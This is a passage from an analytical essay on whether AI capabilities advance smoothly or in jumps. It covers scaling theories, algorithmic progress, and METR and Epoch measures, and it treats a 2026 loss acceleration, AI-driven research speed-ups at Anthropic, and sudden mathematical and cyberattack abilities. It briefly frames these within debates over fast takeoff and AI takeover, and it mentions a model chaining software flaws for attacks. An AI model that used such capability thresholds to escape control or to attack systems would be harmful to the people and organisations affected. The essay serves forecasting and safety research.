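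"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimated an α of 0.083 for the Pythia models. If the theory is right, the most common piece accounts for about 8% of all the loss that learning can remove, and the thousandth for less than 0.005%. To halve the remaining loss, a network would need about 4,200 times as many pieces. Learning one of the earliest pieces could visibly lower the average loss, but after the first few hundred, no single piece could.

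This is weaker support for Hanson than it seems, because loss depends on how often a skill helps to predict text, not on how much the skill is worth. A skill that helps with one word in a million could be the last one an AI needs to do a scientist's job.

According to the theory, a task improves suddenly if it depends on one piece, or on several that the network learns at about the same scale. It improves gradually if the network learns its pieces at very different scales. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns in how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens, but most tokens improved at several scales. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns is discrete, since some gradual improvement may not consist of discrete steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law from the structure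 of the data but suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues' theory also treats the pieces as independent, so it doesn't model a missing gear, which other pieces depend on.

### When the pieces connect

Percolation theory, which Lubana and colleagues apply to neural networks, describes what happens when separate pieces link up. If random pairs from a large number of points are joined one link at a time, the links at first form many small clusters. Once each point has more than one link on average, a single cluster begins to take over. It contains 18% of all the points at an average of 1.1 links, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. The condition is the same as *k* = 1 in Fermi's pile, because each link must lead on average to at least one more. All the links are equally small, and the big cluster grows rapidly past the threshold rather than appearing at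 full size.

Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A thing can have properties only from its own class. If the training text mentions a walking man, a stoic man and a stoic lawyer, a network could follow these links to infer that lawyers can walk. For a class with *m* things and *n* properties, the threshold at which a network could begin to infer unseen pairs is about √(*mn*) seen pairs. With 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is roughly 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs, or a quarter of one percent.

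The theory predicts that the delay before the threshold grows in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. When Lubana and colleagues varied this number, the delay matched the prediction when the network was learning which descriptions fit which things. But for unscrambling sentences that contained such descriptions, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, which they could not explain.

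The same experiment shows several abilities improving together. The network learned grammar in about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, it went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects sensibly to always doing so. Soon afterward, it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences from given words. Both tasks needed the same knowledge, so the network reached their thresholds at nearly the same time. Someone who tracked that knowledge directly could have predicted roughly when both tasks would improve.

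### Luck and warning signs

A sudden ability may not have a fixed threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, the networks differed only in the random choices made in training, such as their starting parameters. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The split remained under a continuous score. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained one network of each size would have seen a jump at a size determined by luck.

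There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier. Networks with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were. Some succeeded with three layers, well below the depth at which most did. Baherwani and colleagues found similar randomness in the Pythia models. At smaller sizes, some copies never learned to continue the repeated sequence, while all ten copies learned to do so at each size from 160 million parameters up.

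Luck could therefore put one company ahead for a while. If three companies each train one model with a 50% chance of acquiring some ability, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly one gets it. The others could train again, and a larger model would be more likely to succeed.

Loss changes smoothly, so forecasters would like to use it to predict sudden abilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites a finding that many abilities appear in models of different sizes at about the same loss. Once one model has crossed such a threshold, a developer could tell roughly when the next will. But models with similar loss sometimes differ in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), researchers trained existing models further on a new language. When the training text included some English, test performance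 suddenly rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Without English it never rose sharply, although both sets of models predicted text in the new language about equally well.

Researchers have found other warning signs. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) separate easy questions from hard ones and find that a flat average can hide opposite trends in the two groups. They use those trends to predict when the average will start to rise. A developer can also train a small model briefly on a task to see whether it has an ability that ordinary tests miss. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers brought out hidden abilities in this way. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show that the time an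 induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

All these methods require researchers to know which ability to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that tests of a partly trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. Researchers still have to check whether any particular jump is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a jump may instead be produced by the measurement, or may be truly sharp only in an idealized, infinitely large model.

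### From one skill to general ability

Most of these experiments used small networks or artificial tasks. Even in a large model, a jump in one skill might have little effect on what the model can do overall. Customers see a jump that happens halfway through training only as part of the difference between one release and the next. Judging whether the field as a whole has jumped requires looking at results over time across many models and tests.

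Induction heads come closest to a jump in general ability, because they help a model with almost any text that repeats something. They form in ordinary transformers with at least two layers, so rival companies all get them. In large models they form in the first 1% or 2% of training, so no company has to release a model without them. A similarly broad mechanism could put one company far ahead only if it formed late in training, at a scale no other company had reached.

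## How even has AI progress been?

The history of AI since about 2012 can test both Hanson's claim that AI improves through many small advances and the separate claim that its ability rises without jumps. The second claim could be false even if Hanson is right.

### Where the gains came from

An advance in algorithms can be measured by how much computing power it saves. A method that reaches the same accuracy with half the computing doubles efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula relating a model's loss to its size, training data and date. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, and that the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of between 3 and 46.

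Efficiency rose about 22,000-fold over the period. These gains multiply, so it makes sense to divide the credit among them in proportion to their logarithms. The transformer accounts for 11% of the total if it gave a threefold gain, and 38% if it gave a 46-fold gain. Either share is large for a single design. In the earlier example with 1,000 improvements of ordinary lumpiness, the largest contributed 2%.

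In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which together accounted for less than a factor of ten. From other research, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, while the benefit of many other innovations grew little. By extrapolating to much larger models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. This favors Yudkowsky over Hanson on lumpiness, although the models they trained were far smaller than the ones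 whose gains they were trying to explain.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, gives nearly the opposite picture. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Training became 33 times as fast through 82 recorded improvements, averaging about 4% each. The first 21 gave a 15-fold gain, or about 14% each, and the other 61 averaged little more than 1%. METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contestants, who said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

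This pattern fits Hanson's view, but the contest starts from a transformer, so the 82 steps don't include the transformer's invention. The model is also too small to show the value of ideas that help only at a large scale.

Counting changes can also exaggerate how many were necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor to many small changes rather than a few large ones. A skeptic could answer that the main difference was much more computing power, and that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy fixes that later versions don't need.

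### A large idea can pay off slowly

The transformer may have been a large insight, but AI ability did not jump when it arrived, partly because its advantage grew with the amount of computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this pattern with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

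If the design's advantage grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computing, that factor is about 1.3. Suppose a company discovers the design when its runs take 10²² operations, and its runs then grow tenfold every two years. Efficiency rises 1.8-fold at once, and the design then adds about 14% a year for the next six years, until the gain reaches fourfold. Someone dividing up the credit at the end would attribute the whole gain to one large idea, even though less than half of it came as a jump at the start and the rest looked like part of the ordinary trend.

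The delay also affects estimates of the returns to software research. In another of Davidson's examples, a year's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient in the new, larger training run but only 2.5 times as efficient with the old amount of compute.

The transformer was also less of a single step than people often assume. Attention, its central mechanism, had been important in machine translation for three years, and the 2017 paper combined it with several other ideas. A few months later, other researchers published smooth scaling curves for LSTMs, so predictable gains from scale did not begin with transformers either. Charts of the best loss at each date show at most a bend when transformers took over. The design made better use of computing power that companies were already adding quickly, and its success encouraged them to add more.

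So Yudkowsky can be right that a few ideas account for much of the progress while Christiano is right that it was fairly smooth. The case resembles the tree in the bare garden. It doesn't directly support the missing gear argument, because LSTMs already worked.

### When a new design takes over

In 2025, participants in an online forum argued over how much it would matter if a future AI design didn't descend from the transformer. One side pointed out that the best technology at each date often doesn't descend from the previous best. Cars didn't come from breeding better horses, or refrigerators from improving cold cellars. If AGI follows this pattern, it will come from a line of research that most people now neglect, not from improvements to language models.

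The other side replied that a new technology need not bring a jump in performance, even if it wasn't developed from the one it replaces. By 1910 cars were only a little better than horses. People shipped natural ice from Maine before there were refrigerators, and early refrigerators could contaminate ice with ammonia. Of the examples in the argument, only rockets seemed to bring a real jump. The first side explained the rarity of jumps by saying that a new approach usually starts out promising but bad, and customers switch once engineers have made it slightly better than the old one.

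By the end, both sides accepted that new lineages often displace old ones, but they still disagreed about how fast a new design overtakes the old. Neural networks quickly overtook hand-designed translation systems after 2014. But one participant calculated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers had less than doubled the rate at which the best loss improved. A single new design that led to an AI takeover within a year, after eight years of slow progress, would need roughly an eightfold increase. Byrnes expects a change at least that abrupt from brain-like AI, but there is no comparable case in the history of language models.

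### Two broad measures of ability

Loss and efficiency measure how well companies build models, but seeing whether the models' abilities jumped requires testing what they can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several leading models, and the doubling times in the table are calculated from them.

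| Models | Months apart | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 21 | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 hours to 12 hours | 3 months |

METR first estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the horizon of recent models doubles about every three and a half months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. The last doubling time in the table would be eight months at 5 hours and six weeks at 66 hours, so the data fit both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,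 2026), METR's November update, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 tests in the index and reports that Epoch dates a faster trend to early 2024. The pace roughly doubled around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by trial and error to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that several things changed within a few months, as companies used more computing for each answer and more reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

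One of Epoch's four measures, based on the programming tests in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Those tests give a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models for such conditions. The faster progress may have been partly limited to the kinds of task that companies trained them for.

The two broad measures also may not be independent evidence. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the 2024 acceleration could be an artifact they share, since researchers design tests with current models in mind. Neither measure has a natural unit, so equal gains in score need not be equal gains in capability, just as a gain from 85 to 100 on an IQ test need not be the same size as one from 115 to 130.

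Even if the acceleration was real, it was small compared with past jumps. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models on the company's own version of Epoch's index, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127, and its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's models have lately gained about 29 points a year on this index, according to the forum user dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*. That is nearly twice their earlier pace, so the earlier pace must have been about 15. At 15 points a year, the 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 equal a year and a half of progress. The two models came out eleven months apart, so the jump was about half a year of extra progress. If OpenAI's earlier pace had been half of Anthropic's, the jump would still be just two years.

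Reasoning models look like a fairly large advance that rivals soon copied. They resemble a missing gear in one respect: GPT-4 could already reason usefully step by step, and training that skill directly brought out existing ability. But some of the gain came from using more compute for reinforcement learning. Companies at first used far less for it than for the rest of training, then increased it quickly. Once the two are about equal, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute, so this boost should not happen again.

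Both measures rose steadily before 2024. Hanson and Christiano would expect this, but Yudkowsky can accept it too, since he thinks the important threshold is still ahead, so the trend is weaker evidence against his view than it seems. Growth may have been steady simply because developers fix the most common failures first and leave the rarer ones, which occur only in long tasks, for later. If each release removes the same share of the most common failures, the time horizon grows by about the same factor each time.

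Models' scores on tests may also rise faster than their usefulness. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data on work inside OpenAI. It finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. The messiness of real work seems to smooth progress, as Christiano would predict, though a few months of data from one company can't show how long this effect will last.

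### The acceleration of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in pretraining, the first stage of training. Measured on some of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

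The sevenfold figure is so high largely because the first line is so flat. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in a little over four years, or about 0.055 a year. The recent pace is only about three times that average.

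The size of the jump depends on the baseline in the same way. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 took less than a year after GPT-5.2. At the slow rate it would have taken nearly seven years, so the jump is about six years. With the longer average as the baseline, the jump is about two years. Both are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

The way loss is measured may explain part of the curve's shape. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could look smaller than it was, making the early line too flat. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The change in tokens came in 2024, so it can't explain a fast drop in 2026.

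At least three causes could have produced such a drop, and they predict different things.

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A large insight | Loss drops suddenly at one company, then improves at about the old pace. Rivals lag until they find or copy the idea. |
| AI that speeds up AI research | The pace keeps rising as AI does more of the research, and other leading companies speed up too. |
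| Greater effort | Loss falls quickly while the company uses delayed research and spare computing power, then more slowly. |

OpenAI mostly gives the third explanation, attributing the acceleration chiefly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The forum user gw (2026) suggests a more specific version in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then put its unused computing power into a few larger runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the newsletter Transformer, describes the earlier lull, when companies reportedly saw too little return from larger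 pretraining runs and many considered GPT-4.5 a disappointment.

If gw is right, the acceleration came from an overhang, which small improvements could have built up. On this account, the company saved two years of separate advances for one model, and loss dropped steeply. Loss would have declined gradually if the company had used each advance when it was ready. The jump therefore required neither a large insight nor a missing gear, because it came from the delay in using the advances.

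Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on the same code, about the same as the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence against the idea that only one company had a secret insight. But Microsoft is not a typical rival, because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into the same tokens.

The evidence for feedback from AI to AI research is better at Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) summarizes the results. By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. It found that extra computing power was not the cause. METR thinks new staff, new data or a breakthrough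 might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

The data can also be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, with no change in pace. Three unreleased models rule out that reading. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. A larger model combined with some help from AI could produce that pattern.

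The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't need feedback, which is that Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the two doublings did not combine to make the industry four times as fast. OpenAI's speedup weakens METR's argument from how long the acceleration has lasted, because it also lasted, at a time when AI agents were too weak to do much research.

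A single doubling in pace would not show that *k* or *r* had passed 1, because feedback below that threshold also speeds up research. Above it, the pace would have to keep rising. So far nostalgebraist sees roughly straight lines on both sides of each break, though the data are sparse. The overhang and feedback explanations will be easier to tell apart in 2027, when OpenAI should have used most of its delayed research. If loss is still falling as fast then, gw's overhang explanation will be harder to defend.

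Progress also appears to have sped up in 2024 if measured by Epoch's index of ability, but in 2026 if measured by pretraining loss. Ability rose faster than before in the years when loss hardly moved. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, despite the 22-point difference in their scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

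### Famous problems fall at once

The most abrupt change of 2026 was in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, major results began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. Other companies had similar success. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that Google was also producing proofs.

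AI had already been getting better at mathematics for years, sometimes in big steps. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the best model scored about 7% in 2021, and Google's Minerva scored 50% a year later. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best AI results rose from 28 of 42 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025. In autumn 2026, models suddenly became able to solve problems that nobody had solved. Their mathematical ability had built up over years, so this looks like a payoff threshold.

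The way people score proofs can explain much of the sudden improvement in AI proofs. One serious error invalidates a proof, and a company can make many attempts and use a proof checker to discard the failures. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and errors are independent, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of an error-free attempt from about 0.004% to 37%.

| Chance of an error per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
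|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0000002% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 49% |
| 0.25% | 8% | 99.98% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next. In the last column, solving the problem goes from practically impossible to practically certain within two halvings. A company that counted solved problems would see none at first and then suddenly many. Because the count starts at zero, AI Impacts' method could not measure the size of the jump.

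AI's successes on famous open mathematical problems can come close together, even though differences in difficulty would normally spread them out. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their reach, so the famous ones still open are beyond what the best people have managed. Once AI passes that level, it can start solving problems that have accumulated over decades. This is a good example of the human-competition threshold. AI Impacts considered that argument weak because people differ so much in skill, but for open problems only the best human attempt matters.

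More effort may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already been posing such problems for over a year. A new idea specific to mathematics is also an unlikely explanation, because three companies succeeded. It is less clear that the lower loss made the difference. OpenAI attributes the abilities to better prediction, while Mowshowitz notes that everything about the models was improving together.

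Cyberattacks may have a similar threshold. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *What I learned this week* that earlier models could find single flaws in software, but Mythos could link five flaws that an attacker needed at the same time. Patel attributes any discontinuity to this need for a combination rather than to a sudden rise in intelligence. If a model's chance of finding each of the five flaws rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of finding all five rises from 3% to 59%.

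These two cases favor the threshold view over both of its rivals. They don't require a large insight, and the threshold was not smoothed out before it mattered. One reason may be that nobody knew where the threshold was. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and OpenAI agrees that this was unclear in advance. A famous proof also earns little money, so companies had less reason to pay for an early, expensive success than they would have for an AI that could replace a profession. But the mathematical jump didn't put any one company far ahead, because several crossed the threshold within months of one another.

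Pachocki thinks AI research could be next. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which should slow progress, but its researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks it conceivable that AI will find many of them as soon as 2027. He also expects new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.
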